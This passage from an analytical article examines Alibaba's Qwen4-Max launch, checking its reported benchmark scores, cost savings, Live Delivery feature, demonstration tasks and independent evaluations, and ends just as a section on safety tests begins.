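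Alibaba also hasn't published tests of Qwen4-Max with one change removed at a time. The closest thing to a breakdown for Flash-Next covers the first 276 billion tokens of training. Adding Gated Residual to the older design lowered the loss by 0.026, and the rest of the new recipe, including the n-gram table, lowered it by another 0.032. Those shares could be quite different in a model twenty times as large.

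Changes to the training settings may also account for some of the improvement. The Qwen team trained the same 156-billion-parameter model with its old and new settings for step size and batch size (the amount of text processed before each change to the parameters). The new settings raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 56.4% to 60.6%, a slightly larger gain than Gated Residual produced in its own test.

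## November 16, 2026: the results Alibaba reported

With the general release, Alibaba published Qwen4-Max's scores on 16 benchmarks. PyTorchKR counted four first places for Qwen4-Max, with the other twelve split among Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1. Four equally good models would each win about four of the 16 tests, so by this count Qwen4-Max did about as well as its rivals. Qwen3.8-Max did worse in August, when it won six of 31 tests outright against three American models. But Alibaba chose the tests both times, and a count of wins doesn't show the margins.

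### Two coding tests with opposite results

Alibaba's main claim was that Qwen4-Max scored near the top of coding benchmarks and beat Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Stan, citing FourWeekMBA, noted that the charts were more mixed. The table adds Qwen3.8-Max's August score on DeepSWE.

| Test | Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen4-Max | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 56.6 | 75.7 | 74.2 | – |
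| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | – | 48.5 | 59.6 | 67.2 |

DeepSWE tests software engineering, which means building and changing larger programs. Qwen4-Max scored 19 points higher than the August version of Qwen3.8-Max, a big gain for three months. Its lead over the September update is probably smaller, since that version had extra training in coding.

The lead over Opus 5.5 is only 1.5 points. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, DeepSWE would need about 6,700 tasks for a gap that small to exceed two standard errors, the usual threshold for ruling out chance. The comparison is somewhat more precise than that because both models attempt the same tasks, but it is still safest to call the result a tie.

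Terminal-Bench gives an agent a task to complete on the command line, such as repairing a broken program or setting up a server. Automatic tests then check the machine's final state. Opus 5.5 completed 23% more of these tasks than Qwen4-Max, and Kimi K3.1 completed 39% more. By the same calculation as before, about 160 tasks would be enough to rule out luck as the explanation for Opus's lead, and about 55 would be enough for Kimi's. Qwen4-Max's loss on Terminal-Bench is therefore much better established than its win on DeepSWE.

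A gap of nearly 19 points can come from a small difference in reliability at each step. Suppose every task takes 20 steps and a single mistake makes it fail. A model that gets each step right 98.0% of the time finishes 67% of the tasks, and one that does so 96.4% of the time finishes 48%. Real agents can often recover from mistakes, so this is only an illustration of how a model can write good code and still fall well behind on long tasks.

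The 48.5 is not comparable with the 86.6 that Qwen3.8-Max scored on version 2.1 in August. Version 4.0 has a different set of tasks, and leading models score far lower on it.

#### Which rivals, and at which settings

The claim that Qwen4-Max beat Kimi K3.1 Pro at coding doesn't hold on Terminal-Bench. Alibaba's launch charts list a score of 67.2 for "Kimi K3.1", while Alibaba Cloud's release log lists 65.7 for "Kimi-K3.1-Pro". These may be two versions, or two runs of the same model. Qwen4-Max trails both scores by at least 17 points.

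Alibaba's comparison with Claude Fable 5.1 was already a little out of date, because Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 on November 9. 一水 reported that users were comparing Fable 5.2 with Qwen4-Max within a day of Qwen4-Max's launch. Alibaba had only a week to rerun 16 benchmarks, so its use of Fable 5.1 is no reason to suspect it of choosing a weaker model on purpose. But it gave no evidence that the claim "beats Claude Fable" held for Fable 5.2.

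Stan's article doesn't say whether the scores of 75.7 and 48.5 come from the High or the Xhigh reasoning level, or which settings the rivals used. Different settings could change the scores by more than the 1.5-point lead on DeepSWE. In August, Alibaba ran its own model on Terminal-Bench and used the best published scores for the others, which if anything favours the rivals. If it did the same again, part of the 19-point gap to Kimi could come from better software around Kimi rather than a better model.

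### Work360

Alibaba's claims about efficiency rest mainly on Work360, which the Qwen team built to simulate and classify complex professional work. It sorts that work into 26 broad areas, 182 subfields and 721 specialities, according to DoNews. Qwen4-Max scored 52.69, about 10% higher than Qwen3.8-Max's 47.74.

The meaning of the 52.69 score depends on how the tasks were graded, which DoNews doesn't describe. Suppose a task asks for a review of a company's accounts. A grader could check one final figure against a known answer, or give partial credit for each point that a good review must contain. Another AI model could also compare two reviews and pick the better one. Checking a known answer is the hardest method to fool, but it works only for tasks that have one. An AI judge can grade almost any task, but it may give higher scores to long, polished answers, and a Qwen judge might do the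 same for writing that resembles its own.

Work360 must have a number of tasks other than 721, give partial credit or average several attempts. If each model had made one attempt at a single pass-or-fail task for each of the 721 specialities, 380 passes would give 52.70 and 379 would give 52.57, so no number of passes would give the reported 52.69. None would give the older model's 47.74 either.

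This also affects how strong the evidence for the gain is. With 721 pass-or-fail tasks, 4.95 points would be just under two standard errors, so the improvement would be likely but not certain. It would be clear with several thousand tasks. Either way, the large improvement on DeepSWE makes a real gain on Work360 easy to believe.

A bigger weakness is that the same team built the model and the test. 钛媒体's launch notice repeats Alibaba's statement that it optimised Qwen4 for real tasks in all fields, which is close to a description of Work360. Even if no test question got into the training data, the team could have trained the model on the same kinds of task, in the same format and with the same tools. Qwen3.8-Max may have had less of that training. A law firm or hospital with its own way of working should expect a smaller improvement than Alibaba measured.

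The average also hides differences between fields. A model could score 80 in finance and 25 in clinical work and still average about 52. Anyone choosing a model for one profession needs the score for that profession.

### Where the savings came from

The average cost of a Work360 task fell 62%, from $4.43 with Qwen3.8-Max to $1.67 with Qwen4-Max. TecStudio's *Alibaba lança Qwen4-Max com contexto de até 1 milhão de tokens* (2026) correctly attributes the fall to both fewer tokens and lower prices. It helps to separate the two because token use is a property of the model, while Alibaba can change its prices at any time.

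The token savings depended on the test and on the reasoning level:

| Test | High | Xhigh |
|---|---|---|
| Work360 | 35% | 24% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 49% | 48% |

Accounts of the launch give different figures for savings because they quote different results. Deutscher's "up to 35%" is the Work360 result at the High level, and a claim of up to 50% would be the Terminal-Bench result, rounded up. Someone who uses the model for office work at Xhigh, the default level on Qwen3.8-Max, should expect savings closer to 24%.

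DoNews describes these as savings "at equal performance", which is a little odd because Qwen4-Max scored higher on Work360. Alibaba may have compared the two models at the same reasoning level, in which case Qwen4-Max did better work with fewer tokens. Or it may have estimated how many tokens Qwen4-Max needs to match the older model's score, in which case a user who wants the higher score would save less. PyTorchKR reports the figures simply as the fall in tokens per task, which fits the first reading, and the calculation below assumes that reading.

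#### Tokens and prices

If every price had fallen by 25%, as the prices for new input and output did, a task would have cost 0.65 × 0.75 × $4.43 = $2.16 with 35% fewer tokens, or $2.53 with 24% fewer. Both are well above $1.67, so something else must have reduced the bill. The obvious candidate is cached input, whose price fell by 70%.

It is possible to work out how much cached input the tasks must have used. Let t be the fall in tokens and c the share of the old bill that went on cached input. If all kinds of tokens fell by the same proportion, then

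new cost / old cost = (1 − t) × (0.30c + 0.75(1 − c)).

The left side is 1.67 / 4.43, or 0.377. The equation gives c = 0.38 for t = 0.35 and c = 0.56 for t = 0.24, so cached input made up roughly 38% to 56% of what a Work360 task used to cost. That is plausible for long jobs with many tool calls. At these shares, an average task with Qwen4-Max rereads between 4 and 8 million tokens of cached text. An agent that adds 2,000 tokens to its record at each step would reach that total in about 65 to 90 steps.

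The next table shows what a task would have cost if only one of the two things had changed. Alibaba's cost figure could be for either reasoning level, so the table covers both.

| Change from Qwen3.8-Max | If High | If Xhigh |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer tokens at the old prices | $2.88 | $3.37 |
| The old number of tokens at the new prices | $2.57 | $2.20 |
| Both | $1.67 | $1.67 |

In both columns, lower prices save more than reduced token use. Lower prices alone would have saved $1.86 or $2.23 per task, compared with $1.55 or $1.06 from using fewer tokens.

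The estimate ignores the fee for putting text into the cache, and its assumption that all types of token use fell by the same percentage could be wrong. An agent that finishes in fewer steps sends its record fewer times, and the record is also shorter. If it takes 20% fewer steps of the same size, it rereads about 36% less text. Cached input may therefore have fallen proportionally more than output, in which case the table understates the model's contribution.

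Lower token use also appeared outside Alibaba's own test. 一水 reported that Artificial Analysis found a similar fall in cost on its tasks. Work360's exact percentages don't carry over to other tasks.

#### Why 58% in yuan is 62% in dollars

The DoNews headline gives a price fall of more than 60%, but the article's text gives a fall from 26.58 yuan to 11.16 yuan, which is 58%. Both percentages are right because Alibaba has separate price lists in dollars and yuan, and they fell by different amounts.

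Qwen3.8-Max cost 12 yuan per million input tokens and 36 yuan per million output tokens in China, according to 钛媒体's *千问迎战Kimi、DeepSeek，阿里的胜算在哪？*, compared with $2 and $6 abroad. Both prices work out to 6 yuan to the dollar, as do the old Work360 costs (26.58 / 4.43 = 6.0). For Qwen4-Max, cached input costs 0.5 yuan or $0.075, which is 6.67 yuan to the dollar, and the new Work360 costs have nearly the same ratio (11.16 / 1.67 = 6.68).

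So Alibaba seems to have applied both price lists to the same token counts. At 6.67 yuan to the dollar, the new input price of $1.50 is 10 yuan. Chinese customers got a cut of about 17%, from 12 yuan to 10, while customers abroad got 25%. The model is equally efficient in China and abroad, and foreign customers got the larger cut because they had been paying relatively more.

If Work360's score is roughly a success rate, which is unclear from the published description, the cost per successful task fell 66%, from $9.28 to $3.17. The higher score accounts for only a small part of that drop, and the rest comes from the lower cost per task.

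### Live Delivery

Alibaba also changed how the model hands over long pieces of work. An agent normally works until it considers the job done, and the user sees nothing useful before then. With Live Delivery, the work goes like this:

1. The agent builds a small version that already works and hands it over.
2. It carries on adding content and improving quality while the user tries that version.
3. The user can comment or change direction at any point.
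4. The agent takes the comments into account and hands over the next working version.

In Alibaba's example, the model built a website that explains physics to school classes. 凤凰网 reported that the model delivered 14 usable versions, and that the last had 3D animations, interactive experiments and detailed explanations of the principles.

凤凰网 describes Live Delivery as part of the model, while Deutscher describes it as an extension, Qwen-Live-Delivery-Plugin, which Alibaba has made open source. Both can be true, because a model needs training to plan work in usable stages, and the software around it has to deliver each version and relay the user's comments without stopping the job.

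The main benefit is that users can catch misunderstandings early. If a teacher wanted a site for ten-year-olds and the agent is writing for university students, the first version will probably show it. Without Live Delivery, the teacher might not find out until the agent had spent several hours and a few dollars on the wrong site.

One drawback is that each version has to work by itself, so the agent uses tokens to test and tidy things it may later replace. Choices made for a quick first version can also be hard to undo. This way of working suits a website because half a website is still useful. It is riskier for a legal review, since someone reading an unfinished one may take the absence of a warning to mean that there is no problem.

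Fourteen versions show that the model can keep a growing project working. They don't show whether the final site was better or cheaper than one built in a single run, or how long the user waited for the first version. Live Delivery should shorten that wait, so it would be the most useful thing to measure, along with how many of the user's corrections the agent carries through to the end.

### The demonstrations

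Alibaba's other examples, all of which it ran or reported itself, came from science, manufacturing, finance and its own data centers. When it presented Qwen3.7-Max's work on a chip kernel in May, it gave the same task to rival models, which at least showed how hard the task was. The launch reports by 凤凰网 and DoNews include no such comparison for the new examples, so readers can't tell whether Kimi K3.1 or Qwen3.8-Max would also have succeeded.

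#### A new coolant in 48 hours

In one example, the model worked by itself for 48 hours to find a new coolant. It started with 2.7 million candidate molecules and, after four rounds of design, synthesis and testing, arrived at a material that was made in a laboratory.

A search on this scale has to cover almost 16 candidates per second. At 208 tokens per second, the speed reported for Qwen3.7-Max, a single model would write about 36 million tokens in 48 hours, or 13 per candidate. It can't have reasoned about each molecule in so few tokens, so it must have relied on other programs to calculate properties and discard most of the list, and used its own reasoning to choose the programs, set the criteria and interpret the results. A chemist would work the same way, so this doesn't diminish the achievement, but the quality of the search depended heavily on those programs.

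凤凰网's wording leaves unclear whether the 48 hours include the laboratory work. If they do, the four rounds took an average of 12 hours each, which an automated laboratory could manage if the chemistry was simple. The 48 hours may instead cover only the model's own work, with people or machines making the samples separately.

Synthesis is much stronger evidence than a computer prediction, because it proves that the molecule can exist and be made. A new molecule isn't necessarily valuable, since it may be new only because nobody had a reason to make it before. Whether this one is a good coolant depends on how well it carries heat, whether it stays stable for years, whether it is safe and what it costs to produce. The report gives none of these values and doesn't compare the molecule with any existing coolant.

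#### A molecule for an Alzheimer's target

In the Alzheimer's search, the model looked for molecules that bind to a protein thought to be important in the disease. Its 454 tool calls completed 3,239 computational evaluations, about seven per call. The best molecule's "nominal" binding affinity, or how strongly it sticks to its target, was about 3.6 times that of the starting molecule. "Nominal" suggests that the figure is a calculated estimate, and the report mentions no laboratory measurement.

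A 3.6-fold improvement is small by the standards of such calculations. Chemists usually convert affinity into energy with the formula ΔG = RT ln(ratio), where R is the gas constant and T the temperature. At room temperature, 3.6-fold corresponds to

0.593 × ln(3.6) ≈ 0.76 kilocalories per mole.

Even good physics-based methods are often off by about 1 kilocalorie per mole, and faster methods are off by more. The estimated improvement is therefore smaller than a typical error. Picking the best of many noisy estimates also tends to exaggerate the gain, as with the best of Qwen3.8-Max's 18 ideas for selecting training examples. The new molecule may well bind better than the old one, but it could also bind no better or slightly worse.

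The starting molecule is also easy to beat. A more informative comparison would be a known drug, or what a medicinal chemist achieves with the same software in the same time. Besides binding strongly, a drug must reach the brain and be safe enough to take for years. The example does show that the model could sustain a chain of 454 calls and reach a usable result, which is impressive in itself.

#### Machining a car part

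The third example came from car manufacturing, where the model helped plan a production line, design parts and check how to machine them. DoNews reports that the time people spent programming the machining of one part fell from about 475 minutes to 24. Such a program tells a machine tool which cutter to use, what path to follow and how fast to move, and a mistake in it can spoil the part or break the tool.

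This is the most useful of Alibaba's results for a business because it measures human work, which a factory pays for. A person who used to spend nearly a whole working day on each part could in principle prepare 20 in the same time. But the figure doesn't include the time the model takes to run. If the model runs for three hours after the engineer spends 24 minutes on instructions, the factory saves wages but still has to wait those three hours.

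It is also unclear whether the 24 minutes include checking the finished program, but this makes little difference to the conclusion. If an engineer needed another hour to check it, the total would be 84 minutes, still 82% less than before. The conclusion depends far more on which parts Alibaba chose and how many. A simple bracket that resembles earlier parts is much easier than a new engine block, and a result from one part may not hold for the next fifty. The reports don't name the manufacturer or the person who timed the work.

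#### Improving the systems that run the model

Finally, Alibaba had the model improve some of the systems it runs on. 凤凰网 reports that the cost of using the model in a data-labelling job fell by 10%. It also reports that in the offline rescheduling of CPUs (deciding in advance which general-purpose processors should do which jobs), the time needed to find the best solution fell by a factor of more than 14.

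The second number refers to the software that works out the schedule, which ran 14 times as fast. If it had taken an hour each night, it would now take a little over four minutes, and the processors' jobs would run just as long as before. Alibaba may also benefit if it can now recalculate the schedule more often or include more machines in it, but the speedup alone doesn't guarantee that.

The speedup is still a good test of the model because it is simple to check. If the old and new programs both find the best possible schedule, only their running times need to be compared. How impressive the 14-fold gain is depends on the old program. The gain would be remarkable if that program had been carefully tuned, but less so if nobody had worked on it for years, because easy improvements might have remained. The 10% saving is more modest, but it directly reduces what Alibaba spends, and on a large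 labelling job it could be worth more than the faster scheduler.

For financial research, Alibaba reported only that the model could call 90 specialised tools and produce a PowerPoint report with its calculations in Excel. The tools connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside software. Choosing correctly among 90 tools is difficult. An analyst can trace the numbers in the spreadsheet, but Alibaba gave no error rate for them, which is what an investor would most want to know.

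## November 2026: what outside testers found

Outside testers published their first results for Qwen4-Max within a day of its general release. Artificial Analysis gave it 43 points on the Intelligence Index, nine more than Qwen3.8-Max, 一水 reported. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 46, and the leading American models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had 57 and 59. A chart in TecStudio's *Qwen4-Max fica 3 pontos atrás do Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) shows Claude Fable 5.2 above all of these.

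### What goes into the Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of the index on October 27, three weeks before Qwen4-Max came out. The index combines nine tests in four categories worth 25% each (office work, coding, science and general knowledge). The question and run counts in the table come from Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and the last column shows the best result at launch.

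| Test | Task | Questions × runs | Weight | Private | Best in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Long office projects with many files | 91 × 1 | 15% | Yes | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 1,812 Elo |
| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business software | 657 × 1 | 5% | Yes | Gemini 4 Argon, 78% |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 100 × 5 | 5% | No | Muse Wonder Full, 33% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real software | 132 × 3 | 15% | Yes | Claude Opus 5.5, 46% |
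| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks in a terminal | 66 × 3 | 10% | No | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 67% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research in a terminal | 70 × 3 | 15% | No | GPT-6 Astra, 63% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics | 40 × 5 | 10% | Yes | GPT-6 Astra, 72% |
| AA-Omniscience | Facts, and admitting ignorance | 3,000 × 1 | 15% | Yes | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 points |
| HLE-Diamond | Difficult expert questions | 1,000 × 1 | 10% | No | Claude Opus 5.5, 68% |

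"Private" means the questions or the answers are secret, which makes it harder for developers to train on them. Private tests make up 60% of the index.

Most of the tests give a percentage, but AA-Briefcase compares finished work in pairs and gives an Elo rating. A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of comparisons. The rating is converted to a percentage by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000 (Raschka, 2026). Claude Sonnet 5.5's rating of 1,812 becomes 65.6%, which adds 9.8 points to its total.

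Several tests give no credit for work that is nearly right. On FrontierCode, for example, a change to a program scores zero if it fails any essential check. A total of 43 therefore doesn't mean the model is useless for more than half of such work.

Some of the tests are small, so the total has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points, not counting AA-Briefcase. The standard error of the difference between two models is at most about 2 points. Both figures assume that each test's questions are a random sample of all the questions it could have included. The nine-point gain over Qwen3.8-Max is far too large to be luck, but Kimi's three-point lead is less certain.

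#### Terminal-Bench

一水 reported Qwen4-Max's total but not its scores on the nine individual tests. Alibaba's launch table includes one of these tests, Terminal-Bench 4.0, and shows Kimi K3.1 in the lead. Artificial Analysis also measured 67% for Kimi K3.1 Pro on this test and ranked it first, which supports that part of Alibaba's table.

The scores that Alibaba lists also match three runs of 66 tasks to the decimal. Out of 198 attempts, 96 successes give Qwen4-Max's 48.5%, 118 give Claude Opus 5.5's 59.6%, and 133 give Kimi's 67.2%. Alibaba probably either used the same procedure as Artificial Analysis or copied its rivals' scores from Artificial Analysis's results. Kimi's lead over Qwen4-Max is fairly secure even with only 66 different tasks, but Opus's 11-point lead could partly be luck.

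Terminal-Bench also accounts for much of Qwen4-Max's three-point gap behind Kimi on the index. If Artificial Analysis measured about the same 48.5 for Qwen4-Max, 1.9 of those points come from that test. On the other eight tests together, the two models would be nearly tied, with Qwen4-Max averaging 42.4 and Kimi 43.7.

### What the tests cost to run

Artificial Analysis also publishes the average cost of a task on the index:

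| Model | Index | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, highest effort | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra, highest effort | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, highest effort | 55 | $1.27 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | $3.68 |
| **Qwen4-Max** | **43** | **$3.27** |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low effort | 35 | $0.98 |
| Qwen3.8-Max-0902 | 34 | $10.03 |

The American models' figures date from the launch of version 5. Qwen4-Max costs 67% less per task than its predecessor, according to an outside company. Alibaba reported a similar fall of 62% for Work360.

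Qwen4-Max compares less well with its rivals. GPT-6 Astra's output price is about 11 times Qwen4-Max's, but its cost per task is only 1.9 times as high, so Astra must use far fewer tokens per task. GPT-6.1 Sol scores 12 points more than Qwen4-Max and costs 61% less per task, so anyone who chose Qwen4-Max for its low token price alone could be paying more for worse results.

The cost difference on a single task can be far from the average. 一水 mentions a user who had Qwen4-Max and Claude Opus 5.5 rebuild the same scene from *Toy Story* in 3D blocks, and who reported that Qwen4-Max cost about an eleventh as much. On the index, it costs about a third as much.

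#### Most of the saving came from input

Qwen4-Max wrote about 105,000 tokens per task on average, compared with 171,000 for the older model, or 39% fewer. 一水 presents this as a second reason for the lower cost, alongside the price cut. But output was only a small part of the bill:

- Qwen3.8-Max: 171,000 output tokens at $6 per million cost $1.03, which leaves $8.99 for input.
- Qwen4-Max: 105,000 output tokens at $4.50 per million cost $0.47, which leaves $2.80 for input.

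Cheaper and shorter output saved $0.55 per task, while the input bill fell by $6.19, or 69%. The 70% cut in the cache price would explain the whole fall in the input bill if all the input had been cached text. New text became only 25% cheaper, so if all the input had been new, the model must also have read 58% fewer tokens. Agents read both kinds of text, so the actual reduction in tokens was somewhere between zero and 58%.

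The old model's input was large because it took so many steps. Artificial Analysis' page for the September update lists 14.6 billion input tokens and 151 million output tokens for the whole index, or 97 input tokens for each output token. According to The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher*, the August version took 64 steps per task on one test of office work, compared with 14 for Qwen3.7-Max. As a result, its input was 15 times as large as Qwen3.7-Max's.

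Qwen3.8-Max-0902 took 43 minutes per task on the index, nearly four times the median for comparable models. Qwen4-Max would take about 27 minutes if it also ran at 66 tokens per second.

### Vals AI and SuperCLUE

Vals AI, another testing company, ranked Qwen4-Max 11th on its index with 63.2%. TecStudio reports that this was the highest rank of any Chinese model. A test cost $9.33 and took about 65 minutes on average. Vals AI's *Qwen 3.8 Max* lists the older model at 56.5% and 213 minutes. If both results come from the same version of the index, the new model scores nearly seven points higher and takes less than a third of the time.

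The three best Chinese models tied on SuperCLUE, a set of tests in Chinese. According to 快科技's *千问、腾讯混元与Kimi并列第一，中文大模型最新榜单公布* (2026), Qwen4-Max scored 61.61, Kimi K3.1 Pro 61.46 and Tencent's Hy4 61.01, and differences of less than a point count as ties. The Intelligence Index is mostly in English, which could be why Kimi leads there. Qwen4-Max also scored highest of the Chinese models for avoiding invented facts, at 73.61, up from about 33.

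On SuperCLUE's agent coding test, Qwen4-Max scored 57.69%, 15.38 points more than Qwen3.8-Max-0902. Both numbers are multiples of 1/26, so the test probably has 26 tasks. That would mean the new model passed 15 and the old one 11, a difference that could easily be luck.

The change in timeouts is much clearer. The old model ran out of time on 18 of the 26 tasks (69%), and the new one on none. The average cost of a task fell 87%, to 1.90 yuan. That is a larger saving than either Alibaba or Artificial Analysis found, perhaps because so much of the old model's cost came from unfinished runs.

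### Rankings based on votes

On the voting site Arena, Qwen4-Max ranked sixth in web development with 1,750 points, just behind GPT-6 Astra and just ahead of Claude Fable 5.1.

A visitor to Arena enters a request, gets results from two models without seeing their names, and votes for the better one. A win raises a model's Elo rating, and a win over a highly rated opponent raises it more. The ratings predict how often model A should beat model B:

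P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Here R_A and R_B are the two ratings, and equal ratings give 50%. The September update of Qwen3.8-Max had led what appears to be the same ranking that month with 1,691 points, so voters should prefer Qwen4-Max, with 1,750, about 58% of the time. Qwen4-Max still ranked only sixth in November because Alibaba's rivals had improved faster.

A new model's rating is uncertain because few people have voted on it. With 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the 95% margin is about ±22 points, and narrowing it to ±6 takes roughly 13,000 votes. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) advises readers to treat models within the margin of error as tied and not to compare scores from different Arena rankings. It also notes that votes measure what people like rather than what a model can do.

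Arena's ranking of agents uses a percentage measure instead of Elo. Qwen4-Max was only fourteenth there, which fits its weaker result on Terminal-Bench.

DesignArena, a separate site, ranked Qwen4-Max fourth for slide presentations and fifth for spreadsheets. In spreadsheets it scored 379 points above Qwen3.7-Max, enough to win about 90% of direct comparisons. That gain spans two generations, since Qwen3.7-Max came out in May. Votes are a better guide to slides than to spreadsheets, because a voter may not notice a wrong formula in a tidy table.

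Outside web development rankings therefore give some support to Alibaba's claim that Qwen4-Max beats Claude Fable 5.1 at coding, though the two models rank next to each other. Outside testing on Terminal-Bench doesn't support its claim to beat Kimi K3.1 Pro, since Artificial Analysis gave Kimi 67%, which matches the score in Alibaba's own table.

### Did the index change to hold Chinese models back?

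Some users don't trust the Intelligence Index. GYIBB's *Qwen4 Max Review (2026)* (2026), a summary of online comments, cites several people on the forum Hacker News who alleged that Artificial Analysis changed the index within days of Chinese models nearing the top. One called the timing "quite suspicious".

The index did change often:

| Date in 2026 | Version | Private share | A recent Chinese release |
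|---|---|---|---|
| June 16 | 4.1 | 20% | Qwen3.7-Max, in May |
| August 6 | 4.1.1 | – | Qwen3.8-Max, three days earlier |
| September 4 | 4.2 | 40% | Qwen3.8-Max-0902, two days earlier |
| September | 4.3 | 45% | Qwen3.8-Max-0902, the same month |
| October 27 | 5 | 60% | An update of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, apparently on October 17 |

#### The case for suspicion

Wallstreetcn reported on August 6 that Qwen3.8-Max ranked first on the related Agentic Index, but its lead may have been brief. One user saw it ahead of Claude Opus by 0.1 points, then behind, 58.4 to 59.2, after reloading the page. Artificial Analysis had updated its tests and grading that day.

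Qwen3.8-Max did well on two tests that Artificial Analysis later removed from its index. In September, Artificial Analysis replaced a test of handling bank customers' requests, on which Qwen3.8-Max had come first. Version 5 of the index dropped GDPval-AA, a test of office work on which only Claude Opus 5 had beaten Qwen3.8-Max, according to The Decoder.

Version 5 also widened the gap between American and Chinese models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model that Artificial Analysis classes as open-weight, went from three points behind the leader to 12. GPT-6 Astra rose from 53 on version 4.3 to 57 on version 5. The downloadable Qwen3.8-Max scored 40 on version 4.3, while the September update of the commercial model scored 34 on version 5.

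#### The case against it

Artificial Analysis gave its reasons on September 4, before most of these results existed, when it announced version 4.2. It wrote that it had been working on version 5 for months and would further increase the share of private tests. It wanted harder, more realistic tasks and questions that developers could not train on. It had also held back changes during the big summer launches to keep scores stable, so any update would appear soon after a launch.

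Launches were also so frequent that almost any date would have looked suspicious. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) describes one week in July when four companies, three of them American, released new models.

Earlier changes to the index don't show a consistent bias. In January, version 4.0 cut the top score from 73 to 50 when American models held the first three places, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*. The August update seems to have raised the main scores of Chinese models. The Decoder reported scores of 56 for Qwen3.8-Max and 57 for Kimi K3 at launch, and later reports listed them at 58 and 60. A Chinese model ranks first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which was added to the index in September.

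The component scores allow a better test of the complaint. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed Claude Opus 5.5 by 31 points on HLE-Diamond and by 25 on Terminal-Bench-Science. After weighting, those two tests account for 6.9 of the 12 points between the models' overall scores. Both tests are public, and HLE-Diamond comes from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, not from Artificial Analysis. Terminal-Bench-Science uses automatic checks, which leave little room for grader bias.

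So the move to private questions isn't the main reason for the wider gap. The gap also isn't evidence that Chinese developers had trained on the old questions. If they had, their models should have fallen behind mostly on private tests.

Artificial Analysis still chose which tests to include and how much each counts. But swapping the weights of Terminal-Bench and Terminal-Bench-Science, which would favour Kimi, would shrink the gap only from 12 points to about 10. The complaint that version 5 made Chinese models look worse is correct, but the evidence that Artificial Analysis intended this is weak. Version 5 also can't have been a response to Qwen4-Max's results, because it came out 20 days before the model.

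The frequent changes are a bigger problem for anyone reading old scores. Qwen3.8-Max scored 56 in August and 34 in November, even though the November score is for an improved model. For this reason, Raschka warns against comparing scores from different versions of the index. Even within version 5, Artificial Analysis had switched to Terminal-Bench 4.1 by the time it compared the two Qwen models on its website.

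Users also complained that Artificial Analysis had tested Qwen4-Max at only one reasoning level. Claude Opus 5.5 scores from 35 to 58 points depending on the level, and its cost varies tenfold, so one result can't show whether Qwen4-Max would be better value at a lower level.

### Does it use a million tokens well?

Suppose a company gives the model its contracts with 40 suppliers. The model can answer "What is the late fee in the Henderson contract?" by finding one sentence. The name "Henderson" identifies the right passage, and the rest of the text hardly matters.

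A harder question would be "Which suppliers can raise their prices before we are allowed to leave?" To answer it, the model has to find two facts in each contract, 80 in all, and compare them in pairs. The contracts may use different words for the same thing, and a later amendment may change an earlier clause. If the model gets each fact right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets all 80 right only 45% of the time (0.99^80). At 95% per fact, the chance is below 2%. Both models would look excellent on a test that asks for one fact at a time, where they would score 99% and 95%.

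GDP.pdf measures the harder skill of combining evidence from text, tables, charts and footnotes. Its 100 documents total 4,592 pages. Each answer must meet about 13 criteria on average and gets no credit if it misses one. The best score in October was 33%, which a model could reach by meeting each criterion about 92% of the time.

These documents average 46 pages. At 500 to 1,000 tokens a page, they take up 23,000 to 46,000 tokens, less than 5% of Qwen4-Max's context window. So even the best models make mistakes when combining facts in documents far shorter than a million tokens, although some of those mistakes will come from misreading charts or tables rather than from the length.

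Customers can learn little from the Intelligence Index about how well a model handles long inputs. In version 4.3, GDP.pdf counted for 10% of the score and AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long texts, for 5%. Version 5 removed AA-LCR and halved the weight of GDP.pdf. AA-Briefcase includes thousands of files, but an agent can open the few it needs instead of reading them all at once.

#### The available scores

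SuperCLUE gave Qwen4-Max 77.80 for very long inputs, up from its predecessor's 44.38. Tencent's Hy4 scored 88.86. These scores are hard to judge because 快科技's report doesn't give the length of the inputs or describe the questions. A score of 78 would be very good if the test involved combining facts across a million tokens, but disappointing if it involved finding single sentences in 100,000 tokens.

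Part of the gain may also come from speed. If the older model ran out of time on long inputs as often as it did on coding tasks, it may have lost points without misreading anything. Speed probably doesn't explain the whole gain, since Hy4 gained 41 points over a preview version that had timed out much less often in coding.

Results for other Qwen models come from different tests, so they don't form a single trend. Design for Online's *Qwen* lists 69% for Qwen3.7-Max on long-context reasoning but doesn't give the text length. Alibaba reported 92.9 for Qwen3.8-Max on MRCR v2, using texts of up to 256,000 tokens. Flash-Next, which shares Qwen4's attention design, is still the best guide to how accuracy changes with length. Its MRCR score fell sharply beyond 256,000 tokens, the length of its training texts.

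Qwen4-Max may have been trained on longer texts, so it could do much better, but neither its index score nor SuperCLUE's single number can confirm this. Until someone publishes its accuracy at several lengths, it is safer to split up work that needs more than about 256,000 tokens at once.

Customers can also test the model on their own documents. The best method is to ask questions with known answers, some about one passage and some that combine many, and to repeat them while adding more unrelated text around the same material. Asking twenty questions about a 900,000-token text would cost about $3 for input if the text stays in the five-minute cache ($1.69 to store it and $1.28 to read it 19 more times).

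## October and November 2026: safety tests and safeguards

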